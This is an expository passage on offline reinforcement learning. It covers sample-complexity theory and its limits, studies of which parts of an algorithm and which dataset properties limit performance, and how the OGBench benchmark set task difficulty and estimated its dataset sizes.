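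The maze has twelve cells to act in and C\* = 2.56. For an accepted shortfall of 0.1 (about 8% of the best value), the formula gives 12 × 2.56 / (0.001 × 0.01), or about 3.1 million transitions. The 120 recorded transitions already show the whole route, and every move in this maze works every time. The formula gives a much larger number because it has to hold for the hardest problem with these parameters, such as a maze where each move fails at some unknown rate.

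The constants that the formula leaves out make the mismatch far worse. In the proofs, the constant is about three million for the number of transitions that is certainly enough, and 1/25,088 for the number that is certainly too few. The two differ by a factor of 76 billion, even before the logarithm. Taken literally, the guarantee for the maze requires hundreds of trillions of transitions. The penalty in the proof is also so large that the move north, despite ten recordings, gets a value of zero, just like east.

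Li and colleagues call these constants conservative, and their own experiment supports this. In it, a gambler bets on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time, stopping after 100 bets or on reaching 50 dollars or zero. The researchers set the penalty constant to 0.05, although the corresponding proof requires at least 16. As the sample size N grew from 54 to 22,026, the shortfall fell as N to the power −0.502, close to the theoretical −0.5. The formula correctly predicted how fast more data helps, but it is useless for estimating how much data to start with.

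C\* generally can't be calculated from a dataset either. In Li and colleagues' example, a game lasts two steps. One opening action leads to the reward half the time. The other leads to it at an unknown rate and appears on average once in the whole dataset of K games. If the unknown rate is above one half, the rare action is the best one and C\* is K, but if the rate is below one half, C\* is barely above 1. With a thousand games, C\* is therefore either 1,000 or 1.001. More than a third of such datasets don't contain the rare action, so nothing in them can distinguish the two cases. Levine and colleagues knew of no test that certifies a dataset in advance, and this example shows that no test based on the data alone can work in general.

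### When there are too many states to count

The AntMaze robot's state consists of 29 numbers, two for its position and 27 for its body. Splitting each into ten intervals would give 10²⁹ states, so a formula proportional to S, the number of states, is useless here. Practical algorithms use neural networks, which estimate the values of unseen states from those of similar states. Theorists model this by giving the algorithm a class of candidate value functions. They then ask whether the data required can depend on the size of that class instead of the number of states.

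*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) identifies two strong assumptions behind earlier guarantees for offline reinforcement learning: a bounded concentrability coefficient for all policies, and Bellman completeness. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class of candidates gives another function in that class. A richer class can violate this assumption more severely, so a bigger network is not necessarily safer. Realizability is a more natural requirement, since it only means that the class contains the true value function.

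Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, showed that realizability does not guarantee that offline learning needs few samples, even with good data coverage. In their problems, the value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and the data cover the features as evenly as possible. Any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate the value of a given policy over a horizon of H steps. With 20 features, that is a million samples for six steps and ten billion for ten. The construction uses only about d × H states and two actions, so the difficulty does not come from a large state space.

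The cause is that the Bellman equation passes errors backwards along with the values. When the data come from different states than the policy visits, each step back can multiply the error. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.58 over ten steps. With a single step, the error isn't multiplied, and ordinary linear regression succeeds with a modest number of samples. The result also applies to finding a good policy. If the first move is a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, the algorithm has to know whether the hard problem is worth more than 0.5.

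Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, strengthened the result. He gave the algorithm the exact rewards and transitions wherever it had data, and the best data distribution that anyone could choose in advance for that class of problems. The number of samples it needed still grew exponentially, while an online learner could avoid this growth.

Offline learning can need a very large dataset even when the data have a small concentrability coefficient. Zanette's problems did not show this, because an even spread over features is a weaker condition and no dataset for those problems could have a bounded coefficient. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021), Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues kept the coefficient at 16 or below for every policy and gave the algorithm just two candidate value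 functions to choose between. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples proportional to the cube root of the number of states. For 10²⁹ states, the cube root is about 4.6 billion.

The data in their construction are hard to learn from because they cover too much. They include states that no policy can reach, and these create false correlations with the states that matter. Real data come from states that were actually reached, so Foster and colleagues proved a second, weaker theorem for data collected by policies. In this theorem, the required number of samples is the smallest of three quantities, one of which is 2 to the power C/32, where C is the limit on the coefficient. That quantity is only four at C = 64 and doesn't reach a billion until C approaches 1,000. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but implies little about well-covered data. Theorists are still working on the question,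 and *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs hard problems in which the coefficient for the best policy is only 2, lower than in the little maze.

### Why the bounds cannot size a robot dataset

To use the positive results, a designer would need the concentrability coefficient, which depends on the best policy, and that policy is unknown for an unsolved task. The designer would also need the constants in the bounds, and would need to know that a neural network satisfies something like Bellman completeness, which nobody can check.

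The negative results fail for a different reason. They prove that some problem with the stated properties is infeasible, but not that walking through a maze is one. Results on AntMaze suggest it isn't. If the data required grew exponentially with the horizon, no dataset would be large enough for AntMaze, which has an effective horizon of 100 and routes of up to about 400 steps. Yet later methods solved it with the original million transitions. Physical movement has regularities that the constructed problems deliberately lack, such as nearby states behaving alike.

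According to the theory, longer horizons need more data, and the data must contain the actions of a good policy. How much data is enough has to be found by experiment, so OGBench estimated its dataset sizes from easier versions of each task, and a 2025 study tested hard tasks with up to a billion transitions.

### Changing the amount of data

Seohong Park and Kevin Frans, who led the work on OGBench, and their colleagues published a large experiment of this kind in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024). They wanted to find which part of an algorithm limits its performance. They used methods that first learn a value function and then separately extract a policy from it, so they could give the two stages different amounts of data and plot the scores on a grid. If a score rises only when policy extraction gets more data, that stage is the bottleneck.

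The study combined three ways of learning values with three ways of extracting a policy, across eight environments and 15,488 training runs. Smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones. Some existing datasets were too small, so the researchers collected ten million transitions in the large AntMaze layout, with the same noise as D4RL's data, and one million in the kitchen environment.

The extraction methods differ in how they use the value function. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is the weighted imitation that IQL uses. DDPG+BC adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the estimated value and penalizes it for straying from the recordings. SfBC samples several actions from an imitation policy and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives scores averaged over all the data sizes, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

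| Task | Value learning | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running cheetah, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large AntMaze, any goal | Contrastive RL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large AntMaze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, medium data | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm, from images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

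DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. The amount of policy data always at least partly limited AWR's performance, and extra data for the value function barely helped it on the goal-conditioned AntMaze. This is partly because AWR gives a transition with weight e¹⁰ about 3,000 times as much influence as one with weight e², so a few transitions dominate training and the policy overfits. With a moderate imitation penalty, DDPG+BC did very well on the same maze with only 100,000 transitions, a hundredth of the full dataset. A designer who had tested only AWR would have concluded that the task needed far more data.

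The main exception to the pattern was single-goal AntMaze, where the choice of value learning mattered more. SARSA, which estimates the value of the recorded behavior rather than the best behavior, scored zero with all three extraction methods. Park and colleagues retuned the strength of imitation for every cell of the grid, so these scores, like others from online policy selection, assume ideal tuning.

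In a second experiment, Park and colleagues measured how far the learned policy's actions were from an expert's on the training states, on held-out recorded states, and on the states that the policy itself visits when it runs. They trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks and then continued training it online. In many of the tasks, online training reduced the error on the states that the policy visits, while the other two errors stayed flat. Apparently, the policy had already learned what it could about the recorded states offline, and it failed when it left them. The researchers acknowledge that a good policy can look wrong on this measure if two very different actions are equally good.

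Recording the same states more often would help little. Performance generally improved, as it did in OGBench's cube task, when the expert collecting the data acted with more noise, even though the recorded actions were worse. The advice to data collectors is to put coverage before quality, particularly around the states that the best policy is likely to visit, which is close to asking for a small concentrability coefficient.

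Other gains needed no new data. One method slightly adjusts each action while the policy runs, in the direction that raises the action's estimated value. Another rewrites the robot's position in the maze as 64 smooth functions of its two coordinates. The new description contains the same information, but it made plain imitation of the same recordings much more successful.

### Scoring a dataset before training

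Park and colleagues judged datasets by training on them, which takes a lot of computation. In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2022) proposed two measures that require far less. Trajectory quality (TQ) is the normalized score of the recorded trajectories, on a scale from 0 to 1. State-action coverage (SACo) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. Their reference dataset was everything an agent recorded while it trained online.

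In the little maze, the walks from D to C earn as much as the best policy and the walks from A to D earn nothing, so TQ is 0.5. The recordings contain 12 distinct state-action pairs. If a reference set of 120 transitions contained 40 distinct pairs, SACo would be 12/40, or 0.3.

To test whether the numbers predict anything, Schweighofer and colleagues collected data from six simple environments in five ways, from random play to a trained expert. They repeated each collection five times, which gave 150 datasets. They held the size constant within each environment, at 100,000 or two million transitions, so only the content varied. They trained nine algorithms five times on every dataset, for a total of 6,750 runs.

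Imitation worked well only when TQ was high. DQN and its relatives, which do nothing to keep the policy close to the data, needed high SACo. BCQ, CQL and a similar method, which do keep it close, did well if either number was high or both were moderate. The ranking of algorithms therefore depends on the mix of datasets in a benchmark, and an average over many datasets can hide this. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) also found that broader coverage helped DQN substantially and CQL hardly at all.

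Later work in other fields mostly suggests that coverage matters more than quality. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies very large populations of interacting agents, SACo correlated strongly with performance and TQ was a weaker predictor, except for purely expert or purely random data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that coverage also matters more in factory scheduling. It explains that even poor solutions are informative there because the reward at every step matches the final objective exactly and all trajectories have the same length. This explanation may not apply to mazes.

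Unlike the concentrability coefficient, SACo counts every distinct state-action pair equally, whether or not a good policy would ever use it. If the maze script also explored every dead end but never turned north, SACo would rise while the goal stayed unreachable. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* makes a similar point and adds a third measure, for how densely the data surround the states that matter.

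Counting distinct pairs also works best in small, discrete environments. A walking robot whose state is described by 29 numbers almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every transition is distinct. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that coverage of such spaces becomes exponentially harder to estimate as dimensions are added, and that the limits of the space may be unknown. It estimates coverage by taking the lowest and highest recorded value in each dimension and computing the volume of the resulting box. This measure would count a dataset as broad even if the middle of the box were empty.

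Another way to handle scarce data is to extract more from each recording. In *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a policy to match both the recorded action and the change from that action to the next one. Similarly, fitting a curve takes fewer points when their slopes are known as well as their heights. In their ball maze example, with 20 successful trajectories, ordinary imitation produced jerky movements and a roundabout route, while the added training signal produced smooth movements and a direct route. They report that on small datasets from D4RL and OGBench, the addition keeps performance high on tasks where the underlying algorithms fail or degrade badly. A dataset that is too small for an algorithm can therefore be large enough once this term is added to its training objective.

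## 2024: how OGBench set the difficulty of its tasks

*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL as saturated as of 2024, with little room left for higher scores. Seohong Park, Kevin Frans, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine released OGBench in October 2024 and presented it the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted harder tasks, but they had no formula for the right amount of data, so they risked publishing tasks that no algorithm could learn from the recorded data.

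### What the benchmark contains

OGBench has eight types of environment and 85 datasets. It is mainly used for goal-conditioned RL, and each task has five evaluation goals. The scripts that generated the data did not target any of these goals. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) contrasts this with benchmarks built from human teleoperation, in which each demonstration solves the target task directly.

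Park and colleagues also supply six reference algorithms, all with public code.

| Algorithm | How it works |
|---|---|
| GCBC | Imitates the recorded actions, treating a later state of the same trajectory as the goal |
| GCIVL | Learns values for states only, with IQL's asymmetric error, then imitates the better recorded actions |
| GCIQL | Learns values for actions as well, as IQL does |
| QRL | Learns a distance between any state and any goal |
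| CRL | Learns which later states tend to follow each recorded action |
| HIQL | Uses one policy to pick a nearby subgoal and another to reach it |

QRL's distances obey the triangle inequality by construction. In the plus-shaped maze, if A is three steps from B and B is three steps from C, QRL cannot estimate that A is more than six steps from C. This gives QRL a built-in form of stitching, but the method assumes that each action has a predictable result.

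For ordinary offline RL, with rewards and a single goal, OGBench has 410 single-task versions, one for each of the five goals in every dataset except the three for drawing (82 × 5 = 410). Each version keeps the original recordings and adds a reward for its goal. In the mazes, the reward is −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal. In the robot-arm tasks, it is minus the number of objects not yet in their target state, so an agent with four misplaced cubes receives −4.

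OGBench's recorded trajectories continue even if the robot reaches the goal. The dataset for the large ant maze has 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, so it contains 1,000 end-of-trajectory markers, however often the ant reached the goal. An algorithm that treated these markers as signs of success would learn that the goal is wherever the recording stopped. OGBench therefore stores a separate marker for task completion.

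### Mazes, cubes, puzzles and drawings

Most of the environments come in several versions of increasing difficulty, which differ in one or two respects and share everything else.

OGBench's mazes vary in the robot's body and the layout. The simplest body is a point that moves in two dimensions, the next is D4RL's four-legged ant, and the hardest is a humanoid with 21 joints. The layouts are medium, large and giant. For the point and the ant, there is also a maze with teleporters, which send the robot at random to one of several exits, including a dead end. An algorithm that learns mainly from the luckiest recordings will overrate the teleporters. QRL leads in the ordinary point mazes but does badly in this one because it assumes that actions have predictable results.

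The datasets also differ in how the robot moves. In the "navigate" datasets, the robot wanders between random destinations all over the maze. The "stitch" datasets contain only short walks of a few cells, so a policy has to join several of them to cross the maze. In the "explore" datasets, an ant keeps changing direction at random and makes very noisy movements. In AntSoccer, a related environment, the ant has to push a ball to a target.

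Three environments use a simulated robot arm with a gripper. In Cube, the arm must arrange one to four cubes into a given configuration. The script that generated the data repeatedly picked up a random cube and put it down at a random spot or on top of another cube. The test goals combine such moves. With three cubes, the five goals are to move one cube, move all three, take apart a stack, rotate the cubes through each other's positions, and build a stack. To rotate the cubes, the arm must first put one aside because they occupy each other's target positions, and the script never did this on purpose.

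Scene adds a drawer, a window and two buttons that lock and unlock them. To put a cube in a locked drawer, the arm has to press the button and open the drawer before picking up the cube.

Puzzle is a physical version of the electronic game Lights Out. The arm faces a grid of buttons, each showing one of two colors, and pressing a button flips its color and that of its immediate neighbors. The grids measure 3×3, 4×4, 4×5 and 4×6. Pressing a button twice has no net effect and the order of presses doesn't matter, so no goal needs more presses than there are buttons, but the number of color patterns doubles with each added button.

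| Grid | Patterns | Patterns reachable from one start |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 512 | 512 |
| 4×4 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 4×5 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 4×6 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |

The 4×4 grid is unusual because different sets of presses can produce the same pattern, and only one pattern in sixteen is reachable. The 4×5 grid has just four more buttons but 256 times as many reachable patterns. The largest datasets have five million transitions, so even if every transition showed a new pattern, the data would contain under a third of the patterns on the 4×6 grid. The true share is far smaller because each press takes the arm many steps. A policy can solve the larger puzzles only by learning what a press does and applying that to patterns absent from the data.

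In Powderworld, the drawing environment, the agent has to reproduce a target picture by placing materials such as sand, water and fire on a small grid. The materials then react with one another. The easy version has two materials, the medium version five and the hard version eight.

### The 20 to 30% rule

A benchmark cannot separate good methods from mediocre ones if every method scores 95 or every method scores 0. Park and colleagues therefore aimed for what they call appropriate difficulty. Their rule of thumb is that each type of task should include at least one task that the best current method completes 20 to 30% of the time.

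OGBench does not derive the figure, but choosing one below the middle of the scale makes sense. A method that succeeds 25% of the time can improve fourfold, while one at 50% can only double its score. A 25% success rate is also high enough to measure. Over 750 test attempts, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points either way, though differences between training runs add more variation.

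The rule also gives some evidence that a task is solvable. If a policy trained only on the recordings reaches the goals a quarter of the time, the recordings contain enough information to reach at least some of them within the time limit. D4RL provided no such evidence for most of AntMaze, where nearly every method scored zero.

A score of 25% doesn't establish that 100% is possible with the same data. For instance, if the recorded ant almost never falls on its back, no algorithm could learn from the recordings how to get up again. Scores would stall once falls became the main cause of failure, and researchers could mistake that limit for a weakness in their algorithms. The rule also doesn't cover the harder versions of a task. Success with two cubes shows that the arm can learn to grasp, lift and place a cube from this kind of data. It is weaker evidence about four cubes, which require more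 moves in the right order and can be arranged in many more ways.

Whether a task falls in the band also depends on how the algorithms are tuned. Park and colleagues adjusted the strength of imitation, the most important setting, separately for each environment and type of dataset. A stricter procedure would give lower scores, so a task in the band under their procedure might fall below it under RL Unplugged's offline selection.

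### Scores at release

These are the best success rates among the six algorithms on three of the families, using the standard datasets in which the arm or humanoid moves between random targets.

| Family | Easiest version | Next | Next | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes (one, two, three, four) | 68% | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Puzzles (3×3, 4×4, 4×5, 4×6) | 95% | 26% | 14% | 12% |
| Humanoid mazes (medium, large, giant) | 89% | 49% | 12% | (none) |

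The three families get harder at different rates. Adding a third cube cuts the best score by a factor of ten, while the humanoid's success rate falls by about half from the medium to the large maze and by three-quarters from the large to the giant one. Among these tasks, only the puzzles include a version that scores between 20 and 30%. The cube tasks skip that range between two cubes and three, so a finer scale would need an intermediate task, such as three cubes of which only two need to move.

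The best algorithm also differs between task families. HIQL scores highest in all three humanoid mazes, reaching 89% in the medium one against 27% for GCIQL. With a single cube, GCIQL reaches 68% and HIQL 15%. HIQL's subgoals help a robot walk a long way but apparently don't help an arm grasp a small object precisely. Park and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks hid such differences because representative algorithms often ranked similarly on them.

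### Why publish tasks that nobody can solve

The four-cube task is the hardest in a series whose easier tasks already help researchers compare methods. Every method scores zero on four cubes, so that task gives no signal by itself, which seems to conflict with the designers' own principle. But researchers can compare methods on two cubes today and move to more cubes when two become easy.

Park and colleagues invite researchers to be the first to solve the open tasks. They estimate that the datasets are large enough, based on how much data easier versions of the tasks needed.

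AntMaze is the best argument for including tasks that existing methods can't solve. Almost all the initial scores on its larger mazes were zero, and five years later those mazes still distinguished between algorithms. A benchmark limited to tasks that existing methods half solve would have stopped doing so much sooner. An improvement from zero is also stronger evidence of progress than a two-point gain, which could come from better tuning or lucky training runs.

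The argument against including unsolved tasks is that they are useful only if the data are sufficient to solve them, which a score of zero cannot show. If the four-cube recordings were inadequate, researchers could spend years improving algorithms for a problem that no algorithm can solve from them. The doubt is smaller for the humanoid in the giant maze, where the 12% success rate is low but shows that some routes are learnable.

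### One solved goal behind a low average

Three of OGBench's tasks average near the lower end of the 20 to 30% range across their five goals, and the reasons are visible in the scores for individual goals.

| Task | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×5 puzzle | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 4×5 puzzle, noisier data | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
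| Three cubes, from camera images | 98% | 1% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The policy for the 4×5 puzzle usually solves one pattern and never solves the others, which averages out to the success rate of about one in seven in the last column. With three cubes, the only goal the policy reliably solves is the one that requires moving a single cube.

This weakens the 20 to 30% rule as evidence. The camera version of the three-cube task consists of one easy goal and four that are almost entirely unsolved, yet it falls within that range and so looks partly within reach. Success on the easy goal shows that the policy can see and handle the cubes, but not that the recordings support the longer sequences the other goals need.

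The average score is also a poor measure of progress on such tasks. On the noisier puzzle data, perfecting the first goal would add less than one point, while fully solving a second would add 20. An algorithm could get much closer to solving that second goal, perhaps by getting every button right except one, without raising its score. Scores on these tasks therefore rise in jumps, and a small difference between two methods usually reflects how reliably they solve the goal that both have already learned.

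For each environment, OGBench names the most representative of the five single-task versions as the default, which researchers can use to save time or tune their settings. The default is the second goal for the cubes and the two largest puzzles. The reference algorithms scored zero on that goal in the 4×5 puzzle, so a paper that uses the defaults gets no credit there for the easy first goal.

The drawback is that each environment's score then depends on a single goal again, as in D4RL. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* uses only the default tasks for its analysis, following other recent work. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* runs all five goals in each of ten environments, for a total of 50 tasks. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable, even for environments with the same name. Neither set is comparable with the scores in the OGBench release, because a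 single-task policy has to learn only one goal.

### The reversal between GCIQL and QRL

Park and colleagues also use the large ant maze as a reason to test several goals, because GCIQL clearly outperforms QRL on D4RL's version but does less than half as well as QRL on OGBench's, which has the same maze layout.

QRL leads on each of the five OGBench goals, so it would still have ranked first if the benchmark had kept only one of them. The move from one goal to five therefore can't fully explain why GCIQL leads on D4RL and QRL leads on OGBench. The most likely other cause is a difference in the recordings, though where D4RL places its start and goal could also matter.

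Testing several goals is still sensible, as the 4×5 puzzle shows. But the large-maze comparison better supports a different conclusion, that a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another from the same maze. OGBench addresses this more directly with its variety of datasets than with its five goals. It provides datasets of long walks, short walks and random exploration for the same maze, so a reader can check whether an algorithm's lead holds across them.

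### What synthetic data costs

All of OGBench's data come from scripts and trained controllers in simulation. It has no human demonstrations, which D4RL included for its robot hand and kitchen, and it doesn't imitate the caution of people who run factories, as NeoRL tried to do. Its scripts have access to the exact position of every object, rarely fail at a single grasp for long, and spread their activity evenly over the workspace. Logs from a real warehouse would have gaps, habitual patterns and some wrong sensor readings, and a high score on OGBench is little evidence of how an algorithm would cope with those.

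In return, the designers can control the data. They can make the recorded walks shorter or the actions noisier while keeping the rest of the task the same, so a change in scores has few possible explanations. They also published the scripts and exact commands that generated each dataset, so other groups can run them to produce more data, which isn't possible with a set of 25 human demonstrations. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* uses a dataset of ten million transitions for the giant ant maze, a size OGBench never released, which another group had made with the official scripts at their default settings.

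Individual OGBench experiments are small enough for a university laboratory to run. According to Park and colleagues, training a reference algorithm on a single A5000, a workstation graphics card, takes two to five hours when the policy receives the exact state of the simulation and five to twelve hours when it receives camera images. The largest image datasets can need up to 120 gigabytes of memory.

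*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* trains each method eight times on each of its 50 tasks. At two to five hours per run, those 400 runs would take one GPU 33 to 83 days per method, before any tuning. This computing time helps explain why many researchers report only the default tasks, and so why the five-goal design has had less influence on single-task research than its designers might have hoped.

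Since version 1.2.0, OGBench's single-task environments have determined success from the state before an action instead of the state after it, to match the rewards in the datasets. Park and colleagues expect the effect on scores to be negligible and provide an option that restores the old behavior. They have also added an eight-cube task, harder than any cube task in the original release, and datasets of 100 million transitions for some existing environments.

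## 2024: estimating dataset sizes from easier versions of a task

A success rate of zero cannot show whether a dataset is large enough, so Park and colleagues estimated how much data a hard version of a task needs from the amount that was enough for easier versions. This is dataset-size calibration. Their unsolved tasks include the giant humanoid maze, three cubes, the 4×5 puzzle and the hardest version of Powderworld. They write that these tasks have enough data, "estimated from the amount needed to solve their easier versions".

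The OGBench paper gives no formula for choosing dataset sizes and doesn't plot success against dataset size for any task. The README in its code repository has no sizing rule either. The published sizes and scores still allow a rough reconstruction of the method and show its weaknesses.

### The published sizes

These are the sizes of the standard datasets.

| Family | Versions, from easiest to hardest | Transitions (millions) |
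|---|---|---|
| Cube | One, two, three, four cubes | 1, 1, 3, 5 |
| Puzzle | 3×3, 4×4, 4×5, 4×6 buttons | 1, 1, 3, 5 |
| Powderworld | Two, five, eight materials | 1, 3, 5 |
| Humanoid maze | Medium, large, giant | 2, 2, 4 |
| AntSoccer | Open arena, medium maze | 1, 4 |
| Ant maze, point maze | Medium, large, giant | 1, 1, 1 |

The cube, puzzle and drawing tasks have little in common, but all three families use datasets of one, three and five million transitions. Measuring each family separately would be unlikely to give the same three numbers, so the designers probably chose from a short list of round figures. The sizes also don't depend on what the policy observes, since the camera versions of the cube and puzzle tasks have the same number of transitions as the versions that supply exact positions.

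Each standard dataset for the humanoid mazes has 1,000 trajectories, so the amount of data grows with their length, which is 2,000 steps in the medium and large mazes and 4,000 in the giant one. The longest route in the giant maze takes about 3,000 steps, so a 2,000-step trajectory could not contain it. The ant's trajectories are also longer in its giant maze, but the designers halved their number to 500 and kept the total at one million steps. Since the giant maze is twice the size of the large one, the ant data are about half as dense. The best success rate was still 65%, compared with 91% in the large maze, so the same amount of data was enough for most attempts to succeed.

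The ant's "explore" datasets have five million transitions, five times as many as the standard ones, and five times the usual action noise. The designers apparently made these datasets larger because aimless recordings contain less useful behavior per transition.

### A reconstruction of the procedure

Park and colleagues don't describe their steps, so what follows is a reconstruction that fits the table.

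1. Write one script that performs a basic behavior at random, such as moving a random cube, and use it for every version of the task.
2. Generate a million transitions for the easiest version, the typical size since D4RL, and train the reference algorithms on them.
3. If at least one algorithm does well, keep the same amount for the next version.
4. Where scores collapse, raise the amount in round steps, roughly in line with the number of objects.
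5. Check by other means that the hard goals are physically possible, then publish the task.

The cube tasks match this closely. The datasets for one and two cubes each have a million transitions. The dataset for three cubes has three million, but success still drops sharply.

The number of recorded moves gives a better idea of what these datasets contain. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a billion transitions from the robot-arm scripts contain about ten million basic behaviors, or one for every 100 transitions. At that rate, the datasets with one, two, three and four cubes hold about 10,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 moves, or 10,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 12,500 per cube. A learner sees each cube move at least as often in the four-cube data as in the one-cube data. If the task only required skill at moving a cube, five million transitions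 would be a generous estimate of the data needed for four cubes.

The number of possible cube arrangements grows much faster. If the table had only ten spots and cubes could not be stacked, one cube could be in ten places, two cubes in 90 arrangements, three in 720 and four in 5,040. The recordings would contain about 1,000 moves per arrangement with one cube and about ten with four cubes. With 100 spots, four cubes would have 94 million arrangements, and most would never appear in the data.

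### Extrapolating from two versions

A more careful way to calibrate would be to train on fractions of each easy dataset and find where success levels off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens at 300,000 transitions for one cube and 900,000 for two. Four cubes would then need 2.1 million transitions if each further cube adds 600,000, or 8.1 million if each further cube triples the need. Both rules fit the two measurements, and the five million transitions that OGBench provides fall between their predictions.

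A third measurement would help distinguish between the rules, but it requires an algorithm that solves three cubes, which the designers didn't have. Theory doesn't show which rule is right either, because the sample-size formula for small problems treats every state separately.

The measurements would also depend on the algorithm, as the earlier study of policy extraction found in the large ant maze. A designer who calibrates with an algorithm that uses data inefficiently will provide more than a better one needs, but this does little harm beyond longer downloads. Calibrating on a version that an algorithm can solve by a shortcut is more harmful, because the shortcut may stop working on the harder version.

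### The puzzle calculation

The puzzles are the clearest case of such a shortcut. The table below again assumes about 100 transitions per button press, with presses spread evenly over the buttons. For the 4×4 grid, it counts only the patterns reachable from one starting pattern.

| Grid | Presses recorded | Patterns | Presses per pattern | Presses per button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 10,000 | 512 | 20 | 1,100 |
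| 4×4 | 10,000 | 4,096 | 2.4 | 600 |
| 4×5 | 30,000 | 1,048,576 | 0.03 | 1,500 |
| 4×6 | 50,000 | 16,777,216 | 0.003 | 2,100 |

The figure of 100 transitions is an average, and pressing a button may take fewer steps than moving a cube. The longest puzzle solution takes about 800 steps for up to 24 presses, or 33 steps each. At that rate, the 4×6 dataset would hold 150,000 presses, still fewer than one for every hundred patterns.

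On the 3×3 grid, a learner could almost succeed by memorization. There are 512 × 9 = 4,608 combinations of a pattern and a press, and 10,000 random presses would cover about 89% of them. GCIQL's 95% success rate shows that a million transitions are enough to learn to control the arm and press the right buttons, but it doesn't test whether the policy can handle unseen patterns, because there are hardly any.

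A learner that treats every pattern on the 4×6 grid as a separate case would have to see about 403 million combinations of pattern and press, which takes 40 billion transitions. A learner that already knows that each button always flips the same set of neighbors would only have to see each of the 24 buttons pressed once, which takes 2,400 transitions, not counting any needed to learn how to move the arm. The actual dataset is 8,000 times smaller than the first learner needs and 2,000 times larger than the second needs.

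The designers couldn't know where neural networks fall between these extremes. The number of presses per button stays above 1,000 on the larger grids, so there is ample data to learn what each button does. The estimate of five million therefore assumes that an algorithm will learn the rule and apply it to new patterns.

Extrapolating from the 4×4 button puzzle to the 4×5 one is especially hard. The 4×5 grid has only four more buttons and three times the data, but its recordings contain at most about 3% of the reachable patterns, while the 4×4 recordings could contain most of them. The solutions also get longer. In the worst case, a 4×4 puzzle needs seven presses and a 4×5 puzzle needs 20, and each puzzle's five test goals include at least one worst case. For policies trained on camera images from the noisier type of dataset, the best success rate falls from 84% on the 4×4 grid to 19% on the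 4×5 grid. The fall could come from the unseen patterns or from the longer solutions, and the scores don't separate the two.

### Whether the easier versions were solved

Estimating a dataset's size from "the amount needed to solve" an easier version requires someone to have solved that version. In the release scores, only the easiest versions were clearly solved, and the single-cube task only on the noisier data. On the next versions up (the 4×4 puzzle, two cubes and the large humanoid maze), even the best algorithm succeeded less than half the time. AntSoccer's hard version had only one easier version, on which the best algorithm succeeded 58% of the time.

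If the best algorithm fails on 60% of its attempts with two cubes, we don't know how much data is needed to solve that task. A million transitions might be enough with a better algorithm, or the same algorithm might need ten million. In the second case, the designers' starting estimate was too low, and the datasets for three and four cubes are probably too small as well.

The results from camera images make the optimistic reading more likely. HIQL learned from the same number of transitions, recorded by the same type of script, whether it was given exact positions or images. On the noisier data, it solved the 4×4 puzzle 16% of the time from exact positions and 84% of the time from images. With two cubes, its success rate rose from 2% to 59% when it used images. The best score by any algorithm using exact positions was 29% on the puzzle and 23% with two cubes. Images don't contain more information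 about the cubes and buttons, so a shortage of recorded behavior alone can't explain the low scores from exact positions. Park and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how HIQL represents its subgoals, because this representation gets an additional training signal only in the image tasks.

Success rates also varied widely between training runs on the same data. On the standard 4×4 puzzle data, HIQL averaged 60% from images, with a standard deviation of 41 points over four runs. A million transitions therefore look adequate, or close to it, for the two-cube and 4×4 tasks. There was no comparable evidence for the four-cube task, where the best success rate was 0% from exact positions and 14% from images.

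### What a solver can prove

Designers can show that a task is physically possible without training an agent. Park and colleagues did this for the puzzles with linear algebra. Only the choice of buttons matters, so a set of presses can be written as a list of ones and zeros. A matrix records which buttons each press flips, and the calculations use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of presses with independent effects, and a rank of r means that 2ʳ patterns are reachable.

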